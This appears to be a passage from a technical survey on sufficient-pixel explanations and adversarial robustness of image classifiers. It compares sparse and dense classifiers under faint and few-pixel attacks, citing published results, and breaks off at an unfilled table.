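Bassan, Eliav and Gur build the selection into the classifier. Their method, sufficient subset training, gives one network two outputs: a label and a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each picture passes through the network twice, first intact and then with changes to the pixels outside the explanation. The training minimises a sum of three terms:

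1. the error in the label of the intact picture;
2. the disagreement between the labels from the two passes;
3. the total of the pixel scores, which keeps the explanation small.

They do this during training because finding the smallest sufficient set for a finished network is hard. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for a fixed filler, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case, and it is probably harder still for random or worst-case changes. Even finding a set close to the smallest size is intractable in general. The trained network produces a set almost instantly, while three methods that search after training took two to four and a half minutes per photograph on ImageNet.

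The second pass can set the other pixels to zero, replace them with random values, or alter each of them slightly in the direction most likely to change the label.

| Pictures | Change to the other pixels | Average explanation | Label kept | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | Slight worst-case changes | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
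| MNIST | Zero | 23.69% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight worst-case changes | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Slight worst-case changes | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

The smallest figures come from tests with slight worst-case changes, where the other pixels stay within 0.12 of their original values, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network still receives a recognisable photograph. The 0.46% for ImageNet is the share of pixels held fixed while an attack altered the rest, and the label still changed about one time in five. It doesn't mean that the network can recognise the object from 0.46% of the picture.

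On ImageNet, the methods that held more pixels fixed also kept the label more often. SIS, the type of search that Carter and colleagues used, fixed 0.15% of the pixels and kept the label in 77% of cases. Anchors fixed 20% and kept it in 89%, and a gradient-based search fixed 79% and kept it in 91%. Since SIS kept the label so often with so few pixels fixed, the attack on the other 99.85% must usually have failed. The score therefore depends heavily on the attack's strength and is poor evidence that the chosen pixels were the important ones.

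On MNIST, the label stayed the same 99.1% of the time when random noise replaced all but 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels. The values of five pixels probably couldn't identify ten digits so reliably unless their positions also carried some of the information. Because the same training shapes both the selection and the label, the model could learn to encode the label in its choice of pixels. Such a code would score well on size, speed and agreement between the two passes. A separate evaluator like that of Jethani and colleagues would be a better test.

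Bassan and colleagues say that weaker penalties would preserve accuracy but might make the explanations worse. The training also changes the classifier, so the explanations apply to the new network, and an engineer can't use them to learn why the old one made a mistake.

### A plausible explanation can hide a bad habit

People tend to trust an explanation that highlights the object. Explanation-guided learning tries to use this by training a network on pictures in which people have marked the part that should matter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether networks trained this way rely on the marked parts.

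One experiment used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs, with a misleading clue to the class added. Depending on the version, the clue was a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. During training the clue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of pictures. In the main test it was random, so networks that had relied on it lost accuracy.

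Some of the training methods changed the pictures. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the networks relied more on the clothing. The most successful of these methods also trained the network on the clothing alone. Other methods changed the attribution map, by penalising scores outside the clothing or by matching the map to the clothing's outline. These moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the clothing but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so the explanations improved far more than the networks' behaviour.

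Dembinsky and colleagues also checked whether the maps reflected what the networks relied on, by altering pixels in order of their scores and seeing whether the highest-scoring ones had the earliest and largest effects. When the corner square matched the class in 95% of training pictures, a ResNet18 trained with all the methods combined became more accurate, relied more on the clothing, and produced maps that highlighted the clothing more. But the maps did worse on this check. The researchers think the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network did, and so no longer showed the network's remaining sensitivity to the square.

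For an ordinary network that relies on the square, a map that highlights the corner is an excellent explanation because it is small, accurate, and makes it obvious that something is wrong. A neat outline of a shirt would look more sensible but be less useful. The experiment used artificial pictures and clues, so the effects may differ in size for medical scans or street scenes. It still shows that checking whether a map matches human expectations can't replace testing what the network does.

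### When the evidence really is spread out

The colour cast was harder to deal with than the corner square. It tints the clothing as well as the background, so removing the background doesn't eliminate it, and training on the clothing alone brought weaker and less consistent gains. A small set of pixels is a poor explanation for a decision based on such a cast.

Suppose that a picture has 100 pixels, each with a redness of 0.6, and a classifier outputs "yes" if the average redness is at least 0.5. If black replaces the hidden pixels, 83 visible pixels give an average of 0.498, and 84 give 0.504. The smallest sufficient sets therefore have 84 pixels. Any 84 will do, so there are more than a quintillion equally good explanations, and each leaves out 16 pixels that matter as much as the others. A map that gives every pixel the same score is more accurate, and the sentence "the picture is reddish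 overall" is better still, particularly if it includes the threshold. An explanation can therefore be short even when the evidence covers the whole image, as long as it doesn't have to be a list of pixels.

Evidence can be spread across an image without involving many pixels. Doctors can diagnose an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray by comparing the greatest width of the heart with the width of the chest. A few pixels on the left and right edges of the heart and chest could be enough to measure both widths, but they lie far apart and mean nothing separately. A smaller set that showed only part of the heart's outline would omit the comparison. The regions selected by REAL-X lay around the margins of the heart, which fits this method better than a single compact region would.

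### Do short explanations help people?

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to review 50 of these X-rays. For each one, the radiologists ranked the regions selected by four methods according to whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The other three methods, which were jointly trained, had classified at least 73% of the X-rays correctly with their own predictors, but only 52% to 54% with the separate evaluator. The radiologists' lower rankings of these methods are consistent with that drop.

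This is useful evidence against encoded explanations, but it compares explanation methods rather than explanations of different lengths. The radiologists also only rated the selections, so we don't know whether the best ones would have improved a diagnosis. The doctors in the retinal study by Djoumessi and colleagues did make decisions, but that study doesn't compare short explanations with full ones either. Carter and colleagues showed volunteers different amounts of each picture, but asked them to name the object rather than to understand the network.

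*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* presents its pixel sets as a way to divide an image by the role each part plays in the classifier's decision. It does not claim that these sets are easier for people to interpret than other explanations.

A direct test would give different groups of people different explanations of the same decisions: one minimal set, several minimal sets, a complete set or a full attribution map. Each person would then predict what the network does when someone covers part of the picture, and the researchers would record accuracy and time. A single minimal set would probably be the quickest to read, but it might also lead to the most confident wrong answers, especially for photographs like the bee-eater, where covering one sufficient set of pixels may leave another visible.

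## Why would sparse evidence resist faint changes but not few-pixel changes?

A faint change alters every pixel slightly, so it has little total effect on a classifier that uses only a few of them. A few-pixel change concentrates on the pixels that matter most, and a classifier that uses few pixels relies heavily on each one. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the maximum size of both effects. Sparsity helps against faint changes only if the chosen pixels carry stronger evidence than the others. Redundancy, meaning several separate sets of pixels that each support the decision, can partly offset the weakness against few-pixel changes.

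### Two bounds for a linear score

A linear classifier can choose between two classes by the sign of its score. The score is w·x plus a constant, where x is the list of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and w is the list of weights. Suppose a picture has a positive score and is classified correctly. To change the label, an attacker has to lower the score by at least its distance from zero, which is called the margin.

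If the attacker changes pixel i by dᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢdᵢ. In a faint change of size e, each dᵢ can be anywhere between −e and e. The score falls most if the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by e and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by e. Each pixel then lowers the score by e|wᵢ|, so the score can fall by at most e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, which a sparsity penalty keeps small.

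A few-pixel change can alter k pixels by up to 1 each, from black to white or white to black. Altering pixel i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the attacker picks the pixels with the largest absolute weights. The total drop is at most the sum of those k weights' absolute values.

The real loss can be smaller than either bound, because a black pixel can't get any darker. The few-pixel bound depends on pixels having a limited range. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) studies inputs without such a limit, where an attacker who controls a few numbers can defeat a linear classifier no matter how small its weights are.

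We can compare two classifiers, one with 784 weights of 1/28 and one with four weights of 0.5 and the rest zero. Both sets of weights have a length of 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. We assume that both classifiers also have a margin of 1.

| | 784 weights of 1/28 | Four weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 28 | 2 |
| Largest loss from a faint change of 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
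| Largest loss from altering two pixels | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Faint change that can use up the margin | 0.036 | 0.5 |
| Altered pixels that can use up the margin | 28 | 2 |

The faint change overwhelms the 784-pixel classifier but barely affects the four-pixel one, and altering two pixels does the opposite. Going from four equal weights to 784 multiplies the possible loss from a faint change by 14 and divides the possible loss from each altered pixel by 14.

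Equal length makes the comparison fair in one respect, since both classifiers respond equally to random noise. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and either classifier's score typically shifts by about 0.1. The attacker's change is no larger at any pixel, but all its effects push the score in the same direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the faint-change bound to explain why tiny alterations can be so harmful. The bound limits the change at each pixel, but the total damage still grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. A neural network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86%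 to 90% of the attacked digits, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### What if the margins are not equal?

A classifier that adds up evidence from 784 pixels may well have a larger margin than one that uses four. The margin can be calculated from each pixel's support, which is the difference between the pixel's value and the value halfway between the two classes, counted as positive if it favours the right class. If the score is zero when every pixel is at its halfway value, the margin is the sum over all pixels of support times the size of the pixel's weight.

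*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives the smallest faint change that can reverse a linear decision as the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This ratio is the average support per pixel, with pixels that have larger weights counting more. Resistance to faint changes therefore depends on the strength of the evidence at a typical pixel, not on the number of pixels.

Suppose every pixel is pure black or white and supports the right class by 0.5. The four-pixel classifier then has a margin of 1, and the 784-pixel classifier has a margin of 14. Both withstand any faint change smaller than 0.5. But altering two pixels can reduce the four-pixel classifier's margin to zero, while doing the same to the 784-pixel classifier takes 392 pixels. So when all pixels are equally informative, sparsity doesn't help against faint changes and makes a classifier much more vulnerable to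 few-pixel changes.

The equal margins in the table therefore depend on an unstated assumption that the four pixels are more informative, on average, than the 784. A margin of 1 means an average support of 0.5 for the four pixels, but only 0.036 for the 784. This 14-fold difference is why the four-pixel classifier resists faint changes.

The same reasoning applies to each pixel. Giving a weight of size a to a pixel with support s adds a × s to the margin, but it also adds a × e to the amount that a faint change of size e can subtract. The pixel helps under attack only if s is greater than e, so a pixel with real support weaker than e helps on ordinary pictures but hurts under attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reach a similar threshold from each pixel's average correlation with the label.

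### One strong feature and 784 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple statistical model of this conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. With 784 weak features and a mean of 3/28 in the label's direction, each weak feature has the right sign only about 54% of the time.

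Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. Each feature has a mean of 3/28 and a standard deviation of 1, while the average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1/28. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can undo this by shifting every weak feature by 6/28, or about 0.21, against the label. Each weak feature's mean is then 3/28 on the wrong side of zero, and their average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The shift is small compared with each feature's random variation, and it can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore stays 95% accurate under any change smaller than 1 per feature.

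No classifier in this model can be highly accurate both on unaltered inputs and under attack. After the attack, an input of class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like an unaltered input of class −1 with a wrong one. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can be right about the attacked input only by being wrong about the unaltered one. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so each percentage point of error on unaltered inputs allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

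Ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the weak features have a slightly larger mean, 4/28. The trained classifier is over 99% accurate on unaltered inputs and under 1% accurate after the attack.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also consider an attack on the strong feature in the same model. The attacker flips the sign of that one number and leaves the other 784 unchanged, so this is a few-pixel change.

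| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | All weak features shifted by 6/28 | Strong feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In both rows, the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds for every possible classifier in the model. An input of class +1 with its weak features shifted is indistinguishable from an input of class −1 with its strong feature reversed, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. An attacker who reverses the strong feature only when it is correct lowers the 5% accuracy to zero.

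They find a similar conflict between resisting faint changes and resisting small movements of the image. If the strong feature has a known position, an attacker can hide it among the weak ones by shifting or rotating the image. In one version of the model, the attacker can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. One classifier keeps its error rate below 10% against faint changes, and a different one does so against movements, but no single classifier can average much below 42.5% error across both attacks.

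Tramèr and Boneh caution that such models are much simpler than real data and don't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. The proofs assume that only one feature is strong and that the rest are so weak that a faint change can reverse them, but a photograph may contain several strong features.

### Choosing weights for the expected attack

Engineers can use the two bounds to choose a training penalty. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier proof that training a linear classifier against worst-case noise is equivalent, under mild conditions, to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty depends on the type of noise, and for faint changes it is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows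 that adversarial training also produces sparse solutions in linear regression.

If the attacker can make only a limited total amount of change, the matching penalty is the size of the largest weight. Such an attacker does best by changing only the pixels with the largest weights, so the penalty pushes the weights towards equal size. Demontis and colleagues also propose mixing the two penalties, which lets an engineer give up a little security for a classifier that uses fewer inputs.

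They tested five penalties on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits, against attackers who knew everything about the classifier. On the spam and PDF files, where attackers changed a limited number of words or keywords, performance fell most slowly with the penalty on the largest weight. When the attacker tried to make a handwritten 9 pass as an 8, that penalty and the compromise also resisted concentrated changes better.

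The digit example doesn't settle whether sparse weights are best against faint changes. Demontis and colleagues' spread-out attack limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, rather than the largest change at any pixel. The most such an attack can change a classifier's score is that distance multiplied by the length of the weights, and the length is the same for the 784-pixel and four-pixel classifiers above. A standard support vector machine, which penalises length, did well against this attack, as the theory predicts.

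An engineer can also make the input sparse, instead of the weights, before it reaches the classifier. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) did this for a linear classifier in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. Their analysis and experiments on MNIST support it as a defence against faint changes.

### Networks are not linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to faint changes because they behave too much like linear classifiers. They approximated a network's error by a linear function around each picture and changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that increased this approximation. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits.

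*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind this explanation by measuring how networks respond along a straight line from a picture to an altered version. It found considerable non-linearity even within a small distance of the picture, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. So although a linear approximation can find a damaging change, it doesn't give a reliable limit on the damage.

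Non-linear classifiers can also resist faint changes without being sparse. For example, a classifier could round every pixel to black (0) or white (1) before adding up the evidence. If the original pixels are all pure black or white, changing them by less than 0.5 has no effect, even if the classifier uses all 784 pixels in the image. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar mechanism in an adversarially trained MNIST network. Its first layer compared pixels with thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.7, and a change of up to 0.3 rarely pushed a black or white pixel across either threshold. This works on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white, but it is less useful for photographs with many intermediate shades.

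### Every attack must touch every sufficient set

In any classifier, linear or not, every breaking set shares at least one pixel with every guaranteed sufficient set, which links few-pixel attacks to explanations. Suppose a breaking set and a guaranteed sufficient set had no pixel in common. An attacker could then change the label by altering only the pixels in the breaking set. But every pixel in the sufficient set would keep its original value, which guarantees the original label. This is a contradiction, so the two sets must overlap.

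Conversely, any set of pixels that overlaps with every guaranteed sufficient set is a breaking set. The pixels outside it can't guarantee the label, because they would then form a sufficient set that it doesn't overlap with, so some values of the pixels inside it must change the label. The minimum number of pixels an attacker has to alter therefore equals the size of the smallest set that overlaps with every guaranteed sufficient set.

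For example, suppose a rule answers "yes" if pixels 1 and 2 are both on, or if pixels 3 and 4 are both on. When all four are on, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. An attacker has to switch off one pixel from each pair, so the minimal breaking sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Someone who knew only the breaking sets could work out the sufficient sets in the same way.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a version of this duality for whole classes instead of single pictures. Its explanation is a list of pixel values that guarantees a class in any picture containing them, and its counterexample is a list that guarantees some other class. The two lists must give different values for at least one pixel, because otherwise a picture could match both and the classifier would have to give it two labels.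 *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) then proved the version for a single picture. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, that a pixel belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal breaking set.

Software can use this relationship to search for explanations by proposing the smallest set that overlaps with every breaking set found so far and checking whether it guarantees the label. If it doesn't, the check produces a picture with a different label, which reveals another breaking set, and the search repeats. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that using breaking sets to find the smallest explanation is often more efficient than computing it directly. Each step can still be very slow for a large network. Bassan and colleagues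 note that researchers increasingly approximate the sets with verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of networks.

The 2019 paper illustrates the duality with small networks that distinguish MNIST 5s from 6s. It converted the pictures to black and white and allowed only a chosen patch to change, so that a complete search was possible. For one 5 with a 20-pixel patch, the search found 20 one-pixel explanations and a single counterexample, which turned all 20 pixels white and led the network to label the picture "6". For one 6 with a seven-pixel patch, the search found seven one-pixel explanations and a single counterexample, which turned all seven pixels black.

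Within the patch, the first network behaves like the "any" rule in the nine-pixel example, so an attacker has to alter all 20 pixels. But each one-pixel explanation also relies on the 764 pixels outside the patch staying fixed. An attacker who can also alter those pixels might need to change far fewer than 20 in total.

### How much does redundancy help?

The duality implies that if a picture contains m guaranteed sufficient sets with no pixels in common, an attacker has to alter at least m pixels, one in each set, to change the label. More separate sets can fit in a picture when each set is small. A picture of 784 pixels could hold up to 196 separate sets of four pixels, and if it held all 196, an attacker would have to alter at least 196 pixels.

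A classifier can also resist few-pixel changes without having separate sufficient sets. The 784-pixel linear classifier with a margin of 1 keeps its label whenever at most 27 pixels change, so any 757 pixels form a guaranteed sufficient set. Any two sets of that size overlap, so counting separate sets guarantees only that the attacker must change at least one pixel, but the true minimum is 28.

The protection from this redundancy depends on how many pixels are altered, regardless of how much each one changes. A faint change can alter a pixel in every sufficient set, so having separate sets isn't enough to protect against it. The evidence in those sets also has to be strong enough to survive small changes.

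A variation on the model of Tsipras and colleagues replaces the one strong feature with five, each independently right 95% of the time, and classifies by the majority of their signs. Its accuracy is about 99.9%, as high as that of averaging 784 weak features. A shift of 6/28 can't change any of the signs, so it doesn't affect the accuracy. The accuracy falls to 97.7% if an attacker can reverse one strong feature, and to 77.4% if the attacker can reverse two. This doesn't contradict the proof by Tramèr and Boneh, because their attacker had only one strong feature to reverse.

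Redundancy also lets a classifier discard suspicious evidence. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), a classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, drops a few of the largest and smallest products, and adds up the rest. If five products of 1 support the right class and an attacker turns one into −100, the plain total is −96. Dropping the largest and the smallest leaves a total of 3, which has the right sign. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that this approach becomes as good as any classifier in its model as the number of features grows. This approach can't help a classifier with only one strong feature, because dropping that feature would discard the evidence for the right class.

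If a small set of four pixel values guarantees the label "yes", an attacker can turn any "no" picture into a "yes" by setting those four pixels to those values, and adding more such sets doesn't prevent this. The 196 separate sets in the earlier example would protect the "yes" pictures extremely well but leave every "no" picture open to a four-pixel attack, just as the "any" rule is easy to fool when all nine pixels are off. This attack need not work with the small sets that researchers find by filling the rest of a photograph with grey or zeros, because copying those pixels into another photograph need not change its label.

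## Do trained classifiers show this trade-off?

Trained classifiers show only part of the trade-off. A network that receives sparse measurements of an image resists faint changes better than one that receives dense measurements, and training a network against faint changes makes its gradients sparser. But networks trained against faint changes are not clearly more vulnerable to few-pixel changes than ordinary networks. Both fail on most images when an attacker alters 20 to 50 well-chosen pixels, and only training against few-pixel changes has greatly improved resistance to them.

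### Sparse measurements, same network

The most direct test is to make a classifier's inputs sparser and change nothing else. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) did this with principal components in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. An ordinary component is a weighted sum of nearly all the pixels, while a sparse one gives most pixels a weight of zero. On MNIST digits, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, or 39 of 784. They reduced each image to between 100 and 200 components, either all ordinary or all sparse, and trained a small network on them. They also used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and frogs.

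The sparse and ordinary versions were almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures. The attacks ranged over 20 sizes, from 0.01 to 0.20. When a simple one-step attack changed each pixel of a digit by up to 0.1, the sparse version stayed above 95% accuracy and the ordinary one fell below 80%. At 0.2, the sparse version scored about 70% and the ordinary one was close to guessing. Stronger, multi-step attacks widened the gap. The airplane and frog results showed the same pattern at lower accuracies.

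The bound for linear classifiers explains why this could happen. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so the absolute weights add up to 28 if 784 pixels share the weight equally, but to at most about 6.2 if only 39 pixels have weight. A faint change therefore can't shift a sparse component as far.

The sparse version also did better against attacks that limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, although on MNIST the two versions were similar for small changes. Steunou and colleagues credit sparsity here too, but their argument is weaker because the most such an attack can change a component's value depends on the length of its weights, which is 1 for both kinds of component. Something else, such as what the network learned from the components, may explain this advantage.

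Steunou and colleagues did not test changes to only a few pixels, so their experiment covers only half of the trade-off. One of their attacks altered square areas of the picture, but it limited the size of the change instead of the number of pixels changed. The sparse version did slightly better against this attack.

The result of a few-pixel test is hard to predict. A hundred sparse components have about 3,900 weights in total, an average of five per pixel, so together they may still cover most of the digit. Changing one pixel would affect about five components instead of all 100, but it could affect each more strongly.

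### Why does training against faint changes favour sparse gradients?

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes attribution maps sparser, although it rewards only correct labels on altered pictures. For linear classifiers, they proved that training against faint changes tends to shrink the weights of inputs whose average support for the right class is smaller than the size of the attack. This is the same threshold as in the previous section.

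They then tested deeper networks, for which they had no proof. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal attribution and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. If 30% of the pixels shared the attribution equally and the rest had none, the index would be 0.7. They compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the network's weights:

| Pictures | Rise in Gini index, adversarial training | Accuracy lost (points) | Rise in Gini index, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
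|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

Chalasani and colleagues used linear classifiers on two non-image datasets, where the L1 penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. The penalty was much less effective for neural networks, probably because a network can have many zero weights and still let every pixel influence the score through the others.

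*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that goes beyond linear classifiers. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each input value changes. For faint enough changes to the input, the gradient has the same role as the weights in a linear classifier, so the sum of its absolute values limits how far the score can move. Training against faint changes therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on that sum.

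Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one has a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and the other (1, 0). The absolute values add up to 1.4 and 1, so changing each input value by 0.1 can move the scores by 0.14 and 0.10. Penalising this sum therefore favours the sparse gradient. Training against changes of limited Euclidean distance instead penalises the gradient's length, which is 1 for both classifiers, so it favours neither.

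Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer that choose between two classes. As the number of training images and hidden units grows and the allowed change shrinks towards zero, the trained networks approach a classifier with the best accuracy available. If several classifiers tie for best, the networks approach one with the smallest sum of two quantities: the total of the absolute gradients, averaged over the data, and a measure of how large the network's weights have to be.

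The proof has several conditions that practical training doesn't meet:

- It covers a variant of adversarial training that penalises the attack's effect on the score. This matches the usual version only for certain ways of measuring error, and the one that most image classifiers use is not among them.
- The variant also includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, whose strength has to shrink in proportion to the size of the allowed change.
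- Training has to find a network very close to the best possible one for this combined goal.
- The data must have some density everywhere in the space of possible inputs, but real photographs probably occupy only a tiny part of it.

Lunk and colleagues showed this selection in an experiment with two input numbers. They assigned labels by coin flip within a central square, so every boundary between the classes was equally accurate there. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed chance patterns in the training data. After training against faint changes, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the classifier depended there on only one of the two numbers. After training against changes of limited Euclidean distance, the boundary was roughly diagonal, so both numbers mattered.

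### Does the effect appear in larger networks?

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 against faint adversarial changes of different sizes, with five runs for each size, and examined published ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Networks trained against larger changes had sparser gradients, with a smaller sum of absolute values. This was noticeable even when the changes were so small that accuracy on clean images barely fell.

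One of their measures counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold. That count also rises if training just shrinks all the values, so they added Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size. This second measure, which is 0 if all values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero, also rose.

Two other kinds of training did not have the same effect. Stronger weight decay barely changed the Hoyer sparsity of ResNet18. Training against image changes of limited Euclidean size reduced the sum of the absolute gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and fell slightly as the allowed changes grew. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the limit on each pixel's change, as the theory predicts, and not from robust training in general.

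But "sparse" is a relative term here. In ResNet50, most gradient values were very close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. On CIFAR-10 frogs and ships, two-layer networks had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the variant from the proof. A gradient spread evenly over 78% of a picture's 3,072 colour values would score 0.12, and one spread evenly over 65% would score 0.20. Random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.21. The gradients of these small networks therefore became less even, but they still depended on far more than a handful of pixels.

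### Sparse gradients are not fixed positions

A sparse gradient describes how the classifier responds to small changes in one picture. It doesn't mean the classifier reads the same few positions in every picture. Suppose a classifier's score is the value of the brightest pixel. If one pixel is clearly the brightest, the gradient is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. But the brightest pixel can be anywhere, so the classifier still has to check every pixel.

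A sparse gradient also doesn't determine how much damage a few-pixel change can do. The absolute gradients add up to 1 for both the brightest-pixel score and the average of nine pixels, whose gradient is 1/9 at every pixel. Changing every pixel by up to 0.1 can therefore raise either score by at most 0.1. But if an attacker turns one pixel of an all-black picture white, the brightest-pixel score rises from 0 to 1, while the average rises only to 0.11.

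In real networks, the gradient poorly predicts what happens when a pixel changes completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the gradient's predictions with the actual effects of changing one more pixel in partly altered images. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On five ImageNet networks it was near zero or negative, ranging from −0.21 to 0.04.

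A sufficient pixel set is more directly related to few-pixel robustness than a gradient is. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports that an adversarially trained MNIST network tended to have smaller explanations than the same network with ordinary training. Each explanation is a set of pixels proven to be enough to determine the network's label. If the proof allows the other pixels to change only slightly, the result is unsurprising, because adversarial training teaches the network to keep its label under such changes. Such a proof doesn't guarantee the label if a few of the other pixels change completely, even when the set is small.

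### Are the sparser maps more stable?

A sparse attribution map may be easier to read, but it is a poor explanation if it changes for no good reason. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for a class of linear models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. They define instability as the total attribution, across all input features, for the change in error between a picture and its worst altered version. The link is close because, in these models, that total equals the increase in error, which adversarial training limits.

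The equivalence doesn't carry over neatly to deeper networks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. When they added random noise that left the label unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks. But a measure called relative output stability, which compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores, got worse. Lower values are better:

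| Pictures | Gini index, ordinary | Gini index, adversarial | Output instability, ordinary | Output instability, adversarial | Output instability, adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a map can change noticeably even when the network's output hardly does. But adversarial training also makes the output change less for the same noise, so a measure of map change relative to output change can get worse even if the maps become steadier. The table is therefore weak evidence that the explanations became less reliable.

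The proposed remedy is to blur the network's internal values after its first block of layers, both during adversarial training and when the network is used. This kept most of the sparsity and lowered the output instability, though on CIFAR-10 only from 2.55 to 2.54. On ImageNette, adversarial training cut accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 70.8%, and blurring lowered it further to 66.6%.

In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with both adversarial training and blurring. Ratings of trust followed the same order. Some students found the maps from adversarial training sharper but said they left out structure around the object. The students rated their impressions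 of the maps and didn't have to predict what the network would do, so the ratings can't show that they understood it better.

### What happens when a few pixels change?

If sparser gradients made networks more vulnerable to few-pixel changes, training against faint changes should make them worse on that test. The measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* don't support this. The figures below combine four attacks and count a picture as lost if any of them succeeds. They give the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network still labelled correctly:

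| Network | Training | 20 pixels altered | 50 pixels altered | 100 pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
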